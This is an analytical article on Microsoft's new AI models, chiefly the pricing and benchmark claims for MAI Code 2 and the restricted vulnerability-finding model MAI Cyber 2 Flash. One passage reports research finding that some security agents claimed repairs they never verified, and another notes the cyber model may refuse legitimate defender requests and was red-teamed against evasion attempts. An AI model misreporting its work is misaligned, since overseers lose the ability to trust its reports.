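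Sol's rates rise for requests with more than 272,000 input tokens. Aleinikov (2026) calculated in *GPT-6.1 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5* that Sol's price advantage over Opus 5.5 then shrinks from half to about 6%. If the higher rates applied to part of Microsoft's test, Sol used even fewer tokens than this estimate implies.

MAI Code 2's promotional prices for fresh input and output are an eighth of Opus 5.5's. If both models had used the same number of tokens, MAI Code 2 would have cost about 12% as much, or a little more if its cached rate is relatively high. The rest of the gap, down to 5%, comes from Opus 5.5 using two and a half to three and a half times as many tokens. So a large part of the cost difference in Microsoft's most striking claim comes from how long Opus 5.5 thinks and works at its highest effort setting.

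MAI Code 2 used more tokens than GPT-6.1 Sol, however. Its promotional prices are a quarter of Sol's, but it cost 41% as much per task. How many more tokens it used depends on the price of its cached input. OpenAI charges a twentieth of the fresh price for Sol's cached input, and its *Codex rate card* uses the same ratio. If Microsoft does too, MAI Code 2 used about 60% more tokens than Sol. But cached input for Microsoft's previous coding model, MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, costs a tenth of the fresh price. At that ratio, and with the mix of tokens in the 40-step example, MAI Code 2 used only about 20% more.

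MAI Code 2 seems to use few tokens only when compared with Opus 5.5 at full effort, although GitHub advertises its focused responses. Its cost advantage over Sol comes entirely from its lower price per token, and a third of that price difference is temporary.

### When the discount ends

The promotional price runs until 17 May 2027, six months after the launch, and the rates then double. A task that costs 30.9 cents now would cost 61.8 cents, which is 81% of the cost with GPT-6.1 Sol and 10% of the cost with Opus 5.5. Microsoft AI uses "less than half the price" as a heading in its post on the coding models. From May that would no longer be true against Sol, because the task would cost only 14 cents less.

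Microsoft compared its own temporary price with what its rivals normally charge. It disclosed the discount, so the comparison isn't deceptive. A company choosing a model for the next few months should use the promotional price, but one about to rebuild its tools around MAI Code 2, or train its programmers to rely on it, should use the list price.

However, both figures will probably be out of date soon. In August, two months after releasing MAI-Code-1-Flash, Microsoft replaced it with a version whose list price was 73% lower, according to GitHub (2026). By May, Microsoft and OpenAI may each have cut their list price or released a successor.

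The discount matters even more for MAI Code 2 Flash. 송 reported, citing the website Fello AI, that its tokens cost about a tenth as much as MAI Code 2's. Its list price would then be about 10 cents per million input tokens and 50 cents per million output tokens, the same as GitHub charges for GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5. Spcnet.it gave Microsoft's average costs for the two rivals, which can be used to calculate the cost per solved task.

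| Model | Cost per task | Pass rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2 Flash, promotional price | 5.2 cents | 61.0% | 8.5 cents |
| MAI Code 2 Flash, list price | 10.4 cents | 61.0% | 17.0 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna | 8.0 cents | 55.1% | 14.5 cents |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 31.9 cents | 53.9% | 59.2 cents |

At list price, Flash would cost 30% more per task than Luna, and more per solved task too, despite its higher pass rate. Microsoft's claim that Flash costs 65% as much as Luna is true only with the discount.

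The claim about Haiku 5.5 is safer. Microsoft put Flash at 20% of Haiku's price, but the dollar figures give 16%, and at list price Flash would still cost only a third as much. Haiku's high cost is surprising because its basic rates are the same as Luna's. It may have used four times as many tokens. Its rates also rise fivefold above 100,000 input tokens, which could contribute, while Luna's input price only doubles, and only above 272,000. An agent that has read many files can cross Haiku's threshold, and every later step is then billed at the higher rate. A team that keeps its jobs short might find Haiku 5.5 much cheaper than Microsoft did.

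### The cost of a solved task

An attempt that fails still costs money. Dividing the cost per task by the pass rate gives the cost per solved task.

| Model | Cost per task | Pass rate | Cost per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAI Code 2, promotional price | $0.309 | 63.2% | $0.49 |
| MAI Code 2, list price | $0.618 | 63.2% | $0.98 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | $0.761 | 64.1% | $1.19 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $6.306 | 65.3% | $9.66 |

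The pass rates are so close that this hardly changes the ratios. But the calculation assumes that a failed attempt costs only its tokens. That is correct on a benchmark, where a program checks the result immediately, but at work someone has to notice the failure and then repair the code or start again.

If c is the cost of an attempt, p the pass rate and h the cost of dealing with a failure, the expected cost of a task is c + (1 − p)h. Opus 5.5 costs $6.00 more per attempt than MAI Code 2 at the promotional price, and it fails 2.1 fewer times in every 100. It is cheaper overall when h exceeds $6.00 ÷ 0.021, or about $286. That is several hours of a programmer's time, so MAI Code 2 would be the better buy for most everyday work. But $286 is only a rough guide, because the 2.1-point difference is no larger than the likely sampling error.

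The answer changes for work like SWE-Atlas, where Opus 5.5 led by 14.4 points. If the average costs also apply to that benchmark, Opus 5.5 is cheaper whenever a failure costs more than about $42. An hour of a well-paid programmer's time costs more than that, and a wrong answer about a codebase can easily waste an hour because people may build on it before anyone notices the mistake.

The same calculation for GPT-6.1 Sol gives about $50 at the promotional price and only $16 at list price. Sol's 0.9-point lead could easily be due to chance, but even a very small real advantage would cancel out the 14-cent saving at list price.

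Someone also has to check the successful attempts. If a programmer who costs $100 an hour spends 15 minutes reviewing each change, the review costs $25. The total is $25.31 with MAI Code 2, $25.76 with Sol and $31.31 with Opus 5.5. With review included, MAI Code 2 costs 98% as much as Sol and 81% as much as Opus 5.5. Automated checking is cheaper, but it can still cost more than the work it checks. GitHub puts the average Copilot code review at $1.50 on its middle setting, nearly five times the cost of an attempt with MAI Code 2.

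Token prices therefore matter most when people check little of the output, for instance when an agent updates thousands of files and a test suite catches the errors. Popular AI (2026), in *GPT-6 Sol vs Claude Opus 5.5*, similarly recommended OpenAI's cheaper GPT-6 Sol, the predecessor of GPT-6.1 Sol, for routine, high-volume coding, and saw an early case for Opus 5.5 where a bad run could waste a lot of human time. It also reported that Opus 5.5 was faster in early independent tests. Cost per task leaves out speed, which matters when a programmer is waiting for the result.

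### Maximum effort

Microsoft compared the models at maximum effort, which is a reasonable way to show the best each can do but a poor guide to what customers would pay, because many would choose a lower setting.

Opus 5.5 would benefit most from a lower effort setting. If it used only as many tokens as GPT-6.1 Sol did, MAI Code 2 would cost 20% as much as Opus 5.5 at the promotional price and 41% as much at list price. Opus 5.5 might solve fewer tasks that way, although Cognition got its best FrontierCode result from the model at medium effort. MAI Code 2 would presumably become cheaper at lower effort too. A fair comparison would plot pass rate against cost for each model at every setting to find the cheapest one at the quality a customer needs.

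### How Copilot charges for the models

Copilot users pay for tasks with AI credits, each worth one cent. Their plan includes a monthly allowance, and requests use credits based on the tokens they use. Users who run out can buy more at the same rates. GitHub pools the allowances of all users in a business. Completing lines of code as a programmer types uses no credits.

GitHub introduced this system on 1 June 2026. Until then, a quick question and an agent session lasting several hours could cost the user the same amount, and GitHub (2026) said it had absorbed much of the rising cost of running the models. The change gave customers a reason to care which model they chose, five months before Microsoft began marketing its own models on price.

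A Business seat costs $19 a month and came with 1,900 credits in September, according to Inferse's *GitHub Copilot in 2026*. At Microsoft's average costs, that allowance covers about 61 attempts with MAI Code 2, 25 with GPT-6.1 Sol or three with Opus 5.5. A heavy user of agents could use it up on Opus 5.5 in a morning. The allowance covers about 365 attempts with MAI Code 2 Flash, but that model's average cost comes from an easier mix of benchmarks. The number of attempts with MAI Code 2 falls to about 30 when the promotional price ends.

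Short questions cost far less. The Indiana Office of Technology, which publishes Copilot costs for the state's own use, assumes a typical chat uses about 2,000 input tokens and 1,000 output tokens. A chat of that size costs a third of a cent with MAI Code 2, 1.4 cents with Sol and 2.8 cents with Opus 5.5. For someone who mostly asks questions, the choice of model makes little difference to the bill.

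According to GitHub's launch note, both new models fall under usage-based billing. Spcnet.it described their billing in terms of "premium requests", which belong to the older system, where a model uses up a fixed number of requests however long the job is. Some subscribers with annual plans still have that system. GitHub's *Model multipliers for annual plans* excludes them from new models, but the launch note opens MAI Code 2 and Flash to "eligible" annual subscribers, so they would need to check their own plan.

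MAI-Code-1.1-Flash, the previous small model, leaves Copilot on 18 December, 송 reported, so its users will have to switch. It costs $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. Its successor should be cheaper even at list price, unless the successor uses many more tokens.

### Cheap models missing from the comparison

Microsoft compared MAI Code 2 with two models that cost more. GPT-6.1 Terra, OpenAI's model between Luna and Sol, is a closer match on GitHub's price list. It costs $1 per million tokens of fresh input and $5 per million tokens of output, the same as MAI Code 2 at list price. If Terra used as many tokens as Sol, a task would cost 38 cents, which is more than MAI Code 2 costs at the promotional price but well below the 62 cents it costs at list price. Terra might need more tokens than Sol, or solve fewer tasks. Microsoft could have tested this in the same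 harness, and the result would be more useful to a customer who cares about price than the comparison with Opus 5.5.

Google's models would also have been relevant to the comparison. Gemini 3.8 Flash costs $0.75 for input and $3.75 for output until the end of December, and Gemini 4 Hydrogen costs twice as much.

Chinese developers have a reputation for low prices, partly because many publish their models' parameters, so any cloud company can run them. Copilot added its first such "open-weight" model, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2.7 Code, in July. GitHub (2026) called it a lower-cost option and ran it on Microsoft's Azure cloud. But Chinese models are no longer always cheap. The newer Kimi K3 costs $3 and $15, three times the list price of MAI Code 2 and more than GPT-6.1 Sol.

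DeepSeek V4 Flash, another Chinese model, is closer in price to MAI Code 2 Flash. In June it cost 14 cents per million input tokens and 28 cents per million output tokens, according to wombatech. If 송's report is right, MAI Code 2 Flash is cheaper at its promotional price. At list price, its input is still cheaper but its output costs nearly twice as much. Microsoft's comparison also leaves out Meta's low-cost Muse Ember. Ranking these models well would require their cost per task on the same benchmarks, because differences in token use as large as Opus 5.5's would outweigh most of the price differences.

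### Why Microsoft can charge so little

OpenAI sells Terra at the same price as MAI Code 2's list price, and both OpenAI and Anthropic sell small models at about Flash's list price. Microsoft's list prices are therefore ordinary for these classes of model. The promotional price is the main thing that needs explaining.

Smaller models are cheaper to run, and the coding and reasoning models that Microsoft released in June were small or medium-sized. A model that specializes in everyday programming can be smaller because it needs less general knowledge than a model like Opus 5.5. Better software also lowers the cost. GitHub credited the 73% price cut in August to a more efficient model and more efficient ways of running it.

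Microsoft's Maia 200 chip is a weaker explanation. Aleinikov reported that it produces 1.7 times as many tokens per watt, while Suleyman claimed a 1.4-fold gain in performance per watt in June. Even a 1.7-fold gain would cut the electricity needed for each token by only about 40%, and electricity is just one of the costs of running a model. Microsoft may save more by designing its own chips because it avoids paying another chipmaker's profit margin. But it is unclear which of the seven models run on Maia 200. Aleinikov presented the chip as the hardware behind the whole family, but Copilot may still run MAI Code 2 on other chips.

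Microsoft also owns the data centres, so it doesn't pay another cloud company's margin. But while a server runs MAI Code 2, Microsoft can't rent it to an Azure customer. If Azure has more demand than it can meet, using that server costs Microsoft what the customer would have paid.

Microsoft could be selling below cost at the promotional price to win users, or it could still be making a profit. The published prices don't show which. Temporary discounts are common in this market. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, for example, was half price in Copilot until 1 December. GitHub has also accepted losses before, when it absorbed the cost of heavy Copilot use.

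Microsoft has an unusual reason to charge little for MAI Code 2, because many of the customers it hopes to win already use Copilot. When one of them runs a task on Opus 5.5, GitHub charges Anthropic's rates and presumably passes much of the money on to Anthropic, so the $6.31 bill may leave Microsoft with little profit. If MAI Code 2 costs, say, 20 cents to run, Microsoft keeps 11 cents of a 31-cent bill and depends on Anthropic for one less task.

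## MAI Cyber 2 Flash: finding software vulnerabilities, for selected customers

MAI Cyber 2 Flash searches source code for security flaws. Microsoft AI claimed that it beats GPT-6 Astra, one of OpenAI's strongest models, at less than 2% of the cost per task. This is the widest price gap in Microsoft's launch. Developers can't buy the model the way they buy the coding models. Microsoft runs it only inside its own security products and chooses which customers get it, because criminals could also use it to find flaws.

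### How MDASH divides the work

The model runs mainly in MDASH, short for "multi-model agentic scanning harness", which Microsoft detailed in May 2026, according to SiliconANGLE's *Microsoft’s introduces its first agent-powered cybersecurity model* (2026). MDASH runs more than 100 specialised agents on several models. Microsoft has used it to find many vulnerabilities in its own code, as SecurityWeek's *Microsoft Unveils MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, Its First Cybersecurity AI Model* reported.

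A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could use, for example to crash it or to read private data. Some MDASH agents search the code for possible vulnerabilities. Others test each one in a sealed environment without internet access to see whether it is real. Further agents judge how urgent each confirmed vulnerability is, write a patch and check that it works.

The confirming step matters because a language model can easily produce a long list of plausible suspicions that someone has to investigate. Models are also unreliable judges of their own work. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) studied the records of agents that tried to find and repair flaws, and found that some reported successful repairs they had never verified. A separate check catches such errors. It also makes a cheap model more useful for the first search, since each false alarm adds only the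 price of a check, though no later step can recover a flaw that the first search missed.

Findings from MDASH feed into a wider system called Project Perception, which had become Microsoft Perception by Ignite (Holeček, *Security for the agentic era, powered by Microsoft Perception*, 2026). *Microsoft unveils new cyber model, agentic security tools to fight hackers* (Axios, 2026) describes its first three agents, Red, Blue and Green, which together identify weaknesses, work out which are most dangerous, and write and deploy patches. The public preview opened on 3 August (Microsoft, *Rethinking security for the age of AI*, 2026). It was open to business customers who were already testing MDASH, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), which also quotes Microsoft's promise of "a human in control of every critical decision". Whether a person must approve each patch before the agents deploy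 it depends on which decisions Microsoft counts as critical.

### The first security model, July 2026

Microsoft's first in-house security model, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash, came out on 27 July 2026. It was June's small coding model, MAI-Code-1-Flash, with further training on security work. According to Microsoft AI's *MAI-Cyber-1-Flash Model Card* (2026), it has 137 billion parameters, of which 5 billion run for any given token. (The 5 billion parameters that Suleyman gave for the coding model in June were therefore presumably the active ones.)

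Inside MDASH, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash worked alongside OpenAI's GPT-5.4. Suleyman and Gallot (2026), in *Introducing MAI-Cyber-1-Flash inside MDASH*, said that the small model could handle up to 90% of tasks and leave the exceptionally hard ones to GPT-5.4. David Weston, Microsoft's head of AI security, told Axios that the share was roughly 95%. According to the model card, MAI-Cyber-1-Flash replaced 80% of the models previously in MDASH. All three figures may be right, because a model that replaced 80% of the earlier models could still handle 90% or more of the tasks.

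Microsoft said the new arrangement cost half as much as the previous version of MDASH, which ran on three OpenAI models, but its wording sometimes suggested a different comparison. Microsoft AI's *Optimizing the frontier* described the system as beating Anthropic's Mythos, a model known for finding vulnerabilities, by 12 points "at 50% of the cost", which a reader would naturally take to mean half the cost of Mythos.

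The small model took over about nine tenths of the tasks, yet the bill fell by only half. A model with 5 billion active parameters is cheap to run, so most of the remaining cost probably came from the few hard tasks that still went to GPT-5.4. A cheap model that could also handle those tasks would save far more, and Microsoft now claims that MAI Cyber 2 Flash is such a model.

The pair scored 95.95% on CyberGym, a benchmark in which agents reproduce known vulnerabilities. MDASH had scored 88.4% with its earlier models. The Chinese trade site CBINews listed the rivals' scores as 85.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Cyber, 83.8% for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 83.2% for Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash Cyber.

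In August Suleyman and Gallot clarified that the system has three different scores, depending on what counts as success. This makes the lead look much smaller.

| What counts as success on CyberGym | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|
| The agent makes the program crash, through any flaw at all | 96% |
| At least one of the agent's attempts triggers the flaw that the task is about | 90.4% |
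| The agent picks a single answer, and it triggers that flaw | 86.3% |

Microsoft had advertised the most generous of the three scores. The benchmark's public leaderboard lists the strictest, 86.3%. Microsoft's chart showed a ten-point lead over GPT-5.5 Cyber, but if the rivals' scores also used the strictest measure, the lead was 0.7 points, or about 11 of 1,507 tasks. If some of them used the middle measure, the fair comparison is with Microsoft's 90.4%, a lead of nearly five points. Microsoft deserves some credit for publishing all three scores, although it did so more than two weeks after the launch.

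### What CyberGym-E2E adds

For the new model, Microsoft switched to CyberGym-E2E ("end to end"), which is considerably harder than the original *CyberGym* (2025). In the original, the agent receives a written description of the flaw along with the code, so it knows roughly what to look for. In CyberGym-E2E, it receives only the code and the means to build the program, and it has to find a flaw, prove that it is real, and repair it without breaking anything else.

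| | CyberGym | CyberGym-E2E |
|---|---|---|
| What the agent starts with | Unrepaired code and a description of the flaw | Unrepaired code only |
| What it has to produce | An input that triggers the flaw | An input that triggers a flaw, and a working patch |
| Size | 1,507 tasks from 188 projects | 920 tasks from 139 projects |
| Microsoft's headline result | 95.95% (July) | 92.3% (November) |
| What Microsoft tested | MDASH with MAI-Cyber-1-Flash and GPT-5.4 | MAI Cyber 2 Flash |

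The drop from 95.95% to 92.3% is therefore not evidence that the newer model is worse, but nobody can tell from these two numbers how much better it is.

Finding a vulnerability is harder than patching it. When Shi and colleagues gave GPT-5.4 the details of each crash and asked only for a patch, it succeeded on 87.1% of the tasks. It succeeded on 65.9% when it started with only the code, which was still the best result among the models they tested. The typical project in their tests has about 613,000 lines of code, while the typical official fix changes seven lines in a single file. MAI Cyber 2 Flash has a context window of one million tokens, four times that of its predecessor, MAI Cyber 1.1 Flash. At ten tokens a line, the typical project would still be about six times the size of that window.

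The 26-point rise from GPT-5.4's 65.9% in June to the 92.3% in November surely reflects some real improvement in AI, but the limits on each attempt also matter a great deal. Shi and colleagues stopped each attempt at $10 or 90 minutes. When they removed the spending limit for Claude Opus 4.6, whose tokens were expensive, its success rate rose from 37.9% to 62.6%. Microsoft's scores could reflect looser limits as well as better models.

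An agent passes a task on this benchmark if it finds and repairs any flaw in the project, whether or not it is the one on record. That is reasonable, since a newly discovered flaw is at least as valuable as a known one. But GPT-5.4 repaired the recorded flaw in only 22.2% of the tasks, about a third of its successes. If Microsoft used the benchmark's standard measure, the model's score of 92.3% is the share of tasks in which it found and repaired at least one flaw. Security teams would most like to know what share of a program's flaws the model would find, which this score doesn't measure.

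Some of the successful repairs were also shallow, because the agent had added a check where the program crashed without fixing the underlying mistake. Shi and colleagues recommend that people review such patches before using them. All the tasks involve programs written in C and C++ that mishandle the computer's memory. These mistakes cause many of the most serious vulnerabilities in widely used software, but the test doesn't cover other kinds, such as a flaw in the logic of a payment system.

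### Six tasks apart

In Microsoft's test, MAI Cyber 2 Flash scored 92.3% and GPT-6 Astra scored 91.5% on 813 tasks. TrustList's *MAI Cyber 2 Flash* (2026) reports that Microsoft started with 905 tasks and removed 92 that overlapped with its training data. The published benchmark has 920 tasks, and it isn't clear why Microsoft started with fewer.

If each model made one attempt at each of the 813 tasks, the two percentages correspond to 750 and 744 successes. By the formula used earlier for the coding benchmarks, the sampling error is about 0.9 points for MAI Cyber 2 Flash and 1.0 for Astra. If these errors are independent, the sampling error of the difference is about 1.4 points, well above the 0.8-point lead.

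Both models attempted the same tasks, which makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but not precise enough to establish a six-task lead. Significance depends on the tasks that only one of the two models solved. To pass the usual 5% test, MAI Cyber 2 Flash would have to have solved every task that Astra solved, plus six more. If Astra solved even one task that MAI Cyber 2 Flash missed, the lead could easily be chance. Two models from different companies are very unlikely to overlap that closely, so "about equal" describes the result better than "beats".

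The two models also had different reasoning budgets. According to TrustList, one had half as much as the other, but its wording leaves it unclear which. If Astra had the smaller budget, it might well have scored higher with the larger one, though at a higher cost. If MAI Cyber 2 Flash had the smaller budget, its result is more impressive than it looks.

Matching Astra would still be a considerable achievement for a model at this price. Specialisation probably explains it. Microsoft trained the July model in working security environments, where the model could experiment on real programs, and the company has an enormous record of past flaws and repairs to draw on. Astra is a general model, so a specialist may match it on memory errors in open-source C programs but fall behind on code less like its training data. Removing the 92 overlapping tasks doesn't rule this out, because the remaining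 tasks may come from the same projects or involve very similar mistakes.

Shi and colleagues looked for signs that models had memorised the benchmark's flaws by comparing results on flaws disclosed before and after each model's training data ended. They found no statistically significant difference. This is reassuring about general models like Astra, which might have come across a few of the flaws on the web, but it is less relevant to a model trained intensively on security work.

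On a second benchmark, WebExploitBench, MAI Cyber 2 Flash scored 40.4% and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Cyber, another specialist model, scored 38.4% with the same reasoning budget. The benchmark measures whether a model can exploit 110 vulnerabilities in isolated copies of 15 web applications, a skill that attackers use as well as defenders. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) presented it in June as part of a set of tests.

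Two points on a benchmark of this size is about two vulnerabilities, and the sampling error for each model is between four and five points, so this result again suggests that the models are about equal. (Neither score is a whole number of vulnerabilities out of 110. The scores would fit 40 and 38 out of 99, so Microsoft may have left some vulnerabilities out here too, or it may have averaged several runs.) GPT-5.6-Cyber is a fairer rival in one respect, because it also has specialised training, which OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the cyber defense window narrows* credits for its advantage over the general GPT-5.6 Sol. But it belongs to the generation before GPT-6. Microsoft has promised a comparison with another security model in the coming weeks.

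### Less than 2% of the cost

TrustList took the prices behind the cost claim from Microsoft's footnotes.

| Price per million tokens | MAI Cyber 2 Flash | The larger rival, on Azure |
|---|---|---|
| Fresh input | $0.10 | $10 |
| Cached input | $0.01 | $1 |
| Output | $0.50 | $50 |

Each of Microsoft's prices is exactly a hundredth of the rival's, so the mix of input and output doesn't affect the comparison as it did for the coding models. If both models used the same number of tokens, MAI Cyber 2 Flash would cost 1% as much. "Less than 2%" would still be correct if it used almost twice as many.

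The 40-step job from the previous section would cost $3.75 at Astra's prices. With MAI Cyber 2 Flash it would cost 3.75 cents, or 7.5 cents if the model needed twice the tokens. Microsoft would presumably have advertised "less than 1%" if it could, so the model probably used more tokens than Astra. This is consistent with Astra having had the smaller reasoning budget, but MAI Cyber 2 Flash could also have used more tokens by taking more steps.

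One customer reported that, in its own tests, the model used tokens 20% more efficiently than several older rivals. That gain would matter little next to a hundredfold difference in price.

The price claim is better supported than the corresponding claims for the coding models because it rests on list prices, not on a discount that ends in May. Even if MAI Cyber 2 Flash were several points worse than Astra, its cost per solved task would still be a tiny fraction of Astra's. The claim's weakness is that Microsoft compares the model with Astra, an expensive general model, and not with GPT-6 Luna or Claude Haiku 5.5, which have the same basic input and output rates as MAI Cyber 2 Flash. Those two may be much weaker at this work, but if either came close to 92% on CyberGym-E2E, most of the price advantage would disappear.

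As TrustList points out, these are also the costs of running an evaluation, not the prices customers pay. Nobody outside Microsoft can buy the model by the token. Customers will pay for MDASH or another security product, and Microsoft will decide how much of the saving to pass on to them.

Low cost may be worth more in security than in programming. A programmer wants one good solution to a problem, while a security team wants to search all its code and repeat the search whenever the code changes. A lower price lets the team cover more of it. Longer searches also find more. In the tests by Shi and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5's success rate rose from 11.0% with a $5 limit per task to 19.2% with $10, and to 34.1% with no spending limit. Running the same search twice helped little, because agents that failed once tended to repeat their mistakes. Opus 4.5 gained another seven points when the second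 attempt came with a summary of what had gone wrong in the first. At a few cents an attempt, a company could afford to do this routinely.

### Who can use it

Microsoft limited MAI Cyber 2 Flash to selected customers at launch. From mid-December 2026, it plans to switch eligible MDASH customers to the new model automatically, replacing the current one in MDASH's "MAI profile", the setting that uses Microsoft's own models. A careful security team might want to run both models on the same code before the switch, in case the new one misses flaws that the old one caught.

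Access to the July model worked similarly. Microsoft reviewed and approved each customer, and permitted the model only for defensive work within MDASH. The group of possible users grew in September, when Microsoft brought MDASH to Azure Government, its cloud for US public agencies. *Codename MDASH comes to Azure Government* (Phillips, 2026) presents this as a way for agencies to find and prioritise vulnerabilities faster.

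Besides restricting access to the July model, Microsoft trained it to carry out defensive tasks, such as repairing bugs, and to decline offensive ones. It also used training to remove information that could help with harms unrelated to security, such as building weapons. Microsoft's testers then tried to get around these safeguards, partly with an automated system that drew on more than a million conversations designed to mislead a model. An outside assessor found no problems of critical severity. Microsoft acknowledged that the model may sometimes refuse a defender's legitimate request because it resembles an attack.

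### The argument over access

In the July model card, Microsoft justifies restricting access by saying that finding and verifying vulnerabilities is "critical for defenders, but dangerous in the hands of cybercriminals". Both uses require the same skill, and a model can't reliably tell from a piece of code whether the person asking about it means to repair or attack it. Checking the customer is one way to address this. Shi and colleagues also warn that better tools for finding flaws could make attacks easier, and they included only vulnerabilities that were already public and repaired.

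The test results give this case some support, since the models can evidently carry out some attacks. The July model scored 0.314 on CVEBench, which covers attacks on web applications, and its successor succeeded on about 40% of WebExploitBench. However, the July model scored zero in all three categories of ExploitGym, a benchmark of whether models can turn flaws into working attacks. Microsoft tested the model with its safety training included, so the zeros could reflect either that training or a lack of ability.

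However, Microsoft is mostly withholding the low price. GPT-6 Astra did about as well on CyberGym-E2E, and Microsoft sells OpenAI's models on Azure. An attacker who could get past the safeguards on a model like Astra would already have similar abilities, at more than fifty times the cost. Someone trying to break into a single valuable target might pay that, but someone searching thousands of programs for an easy victim might not. Restricting a cheap model therefore does more to prevent indiscriminate attacks than targeted ones.

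Suleyman and Gallot provide much of the case for wide access, even though their company restricts its own model. They argue that attackers already have powerful AI and need to find only one weakness, while defenders have to protect everything. They also say that occasional scans are no longer enough and that the cost of tokens has become the main limit on what defenders can do. If they are right, organisations are exposed while they wait for approval. Microsoft AI described the same tension in June, when it presented MDASH as a way for security teams to use these models safely.

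OpenAI's language is more urgent, with the title of its post on expanding Daybreak, its cyber defence programme, referring to a narrowing "window" for defenders. This seems to mean that defenders have limited time to repair old flaws before attackers have equally good tools. Constellation Research's *Microsoft launches MAI-Cyber-1-Flash security model, Project Perception* reports that Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, defended itself against an AI-driven attack with GLM 5.2, a model from the Chinese developer Z.ai. The case favours access without any approval process and shows that a defender under attack may turn to whatever model is available. But one successful defence doesn't show that the benefits of open access outweigh the harm, since attackers can use the same model.

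Few of those involved seem to want either extreme. Microsoft wants more defenders to use its tools, but it is unclear how many organisations it will approve and how quickly. Keeping the model inside MDASH limits misuse and also gives companies a reason to buy Microsoft's security products, so concern about misuse and commercial interest would lead to the same policy.

Maintainers of open-source software are the most likely to lose out. Every flaw in CyberGym-E2E comes from an open-source project. Many large companies depend on such projects, but the maintainers often have no budget for a corporate security service. Microsoft could help them without releasing the model by scanning important projects itself and sending the maintainers confirmed flaws with suggested patches. The scanning would cost only a few cents per attempt, but maintainers would still have to spend time checking that each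 patch repairs the underlying mistake and doesn't merely stop the crash.

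## The models for images, live speech, medical transcription and decisions

Companies buy the other four models' output in bulk, so price matters as much as it does for code. Quality is harder to measure, because a program can check whether code works but not which of two edited photographs looks better. Testers rely on people's votes for images and on counts of wrong words for transcription.

### MAI Image 2.7

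MAI Image 2.7 creates a picture from a written request, which can include another picture. Microsoft AI's website says it generates images from text, but at the launch Microsoft gave more attention to editing. A user can ask the model to change the colour, material or position of one object, and it should leave everything else unchanged, even over several edits in a row. It can also produce transparent backgrounds, so a designer doesn't have to cut out a product or logo afterwards.

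Microsoft released a cheaper version, MAI Image 2.7 Flash, on the same day. Flash runs Canvas, a workspace where people start from a prompt or a sketch, select part of the result, and replace, move or restyle it. Both models are in public preview on Foundry, where MAI Image 2.7 costs about $35 per 1,000 images and Flash about $10, according to *微软 MAI Image 2.7 登场，用 1/5 价格击败 GPT Image 2.6 登顶* (杨, 2026).

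Microsoft's claim to first place refers to Artificial Analysis's image-editing leaderboard and doesn't cover making images from text. On 16 November, MAI Image 2.7 had 1,215 points on that leaderboard, four more than OpenAI's GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst at its "max" setting. Microsoft AI's *MAI Image 2.5 launches at No. 2 for image editing on Arena* reports a ranking on a separate leaderboard, so the two rankings aren't comparable.

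The points come from blind votes. A voter sees two edited versions of the same picture, without knowing which model made which, and picks the better one. Under the Elo system, which chess players devised to rank themselves, the winner of each contest gains points and the loser gives them up, and more points change hands when the lower-rated side wins. After many votes, the gap between two ratings predicts how often voters will prefer one model to the other. If d is the lead in points, the expected share of wins is:

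share = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400))

Voters would prefer a model with a ten-point lead over its rival about 514 times in 1,000, since 1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−0.025)) is 0.514.

| Lead in points | Expected wins in 1,000 votes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 506 | MAI Image 2.7 over GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, 16 November |
| 10 | 514 | |
| 24 | 534 | The October preview of MAI Image 2.7 over the next-best model at changing scenes and styles |
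| 100 | 640 | |
| 400 | 909 | |

A four-point lead means the higher-rated model would win about 50.6% of votes against the other. If the two models were compared only with each other, it would take about 29,000 votes to show that this share wasn't luck, compared with about 4,600 for a ten-point lead. Votes against other models also help determine the ratings, but it is safer to describe Microsoft's model as level with OpenAI's best than as first.

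The lead may not have lasted, either. When Microsoft released the preview on 27 October, the model had 1,193 points and ranked second to GPT Image 2.5 Sunburst. By 16 November, OpenAI's entry was already version 2.6. Another release or a few thousand more votes could have changed the order again by December.

凤凰网's *微软MAI-Image-2.7-Preview发布，图像编辑AI全球第二* (2026) reported that MAI-Image-2.7-Preview improved on version 2.6 in all ten uses and all seven kinds of edit that Artificial Analysis tests. It reached the top level in four areas: restoring damaged or poor images, edits that require reasoning, scenes and styles, and text and symbols. A shop that mainly needs to correct lettering on packaging therefore has better evidence for choosing the model than one that needs edits outside these areas.

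Voters can only judge the differences they notice. Someone comparing two versions of a product photograph might prefer the one with better lighting and miss that the model had redrawn a button on the product. That would be a serious mistake for a retailer, and Microsoft says the new model avoids this kind of mistake. Counting unwanted changes outside the edited area would test that claim more directly than a preference vote does.

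The price claim is stronger than the ranking. Microsoft says its model costs about a fifth as much as GPT Image 2.6 Sunburst, which implies that the rival costs roughly $175 per 1,000 images. A fifth of the price is a good bargain for edits that people like equally well. But the comparison again uses the rival's "max" setting, and a lower setting might cost much less and lose few votes. Microsoft cautions that the comparison depends on the settings, the tasks and the method of testing.

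Microsoft has disclosed little about how the model works. At the time of the preview it had not released the parameters.

### MAI Realtime 1

Most voice assistants have used a chain of three models. When a caller asks to move an appointment, one model transcribes the request, a second composes a text reply, perhaps after checking a calendar, and a third reads the reply aloud. Each model adds some delay. The system also has to detect when the caller has finished speaking, and it can interrupt by responding too early or leave a silence by waiting too long.

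Microsoft sells good parts for such a chain. MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, released on 1 October, produces a draft transcript a little over a tenth of a second after it receives the sound, and revises it as more arrives. In Artificial Analysis's test, it delivered the final text 0.13 seconds after the speaker stopped, according to Le Fil IA's *Microsoft AI lance MAI-Transcribe-2-Streaming, modèle de transcription vocale en temps réel* (2026). The text model, or the software it calls, is therefore a more likely cause of a slow reply than transcription.

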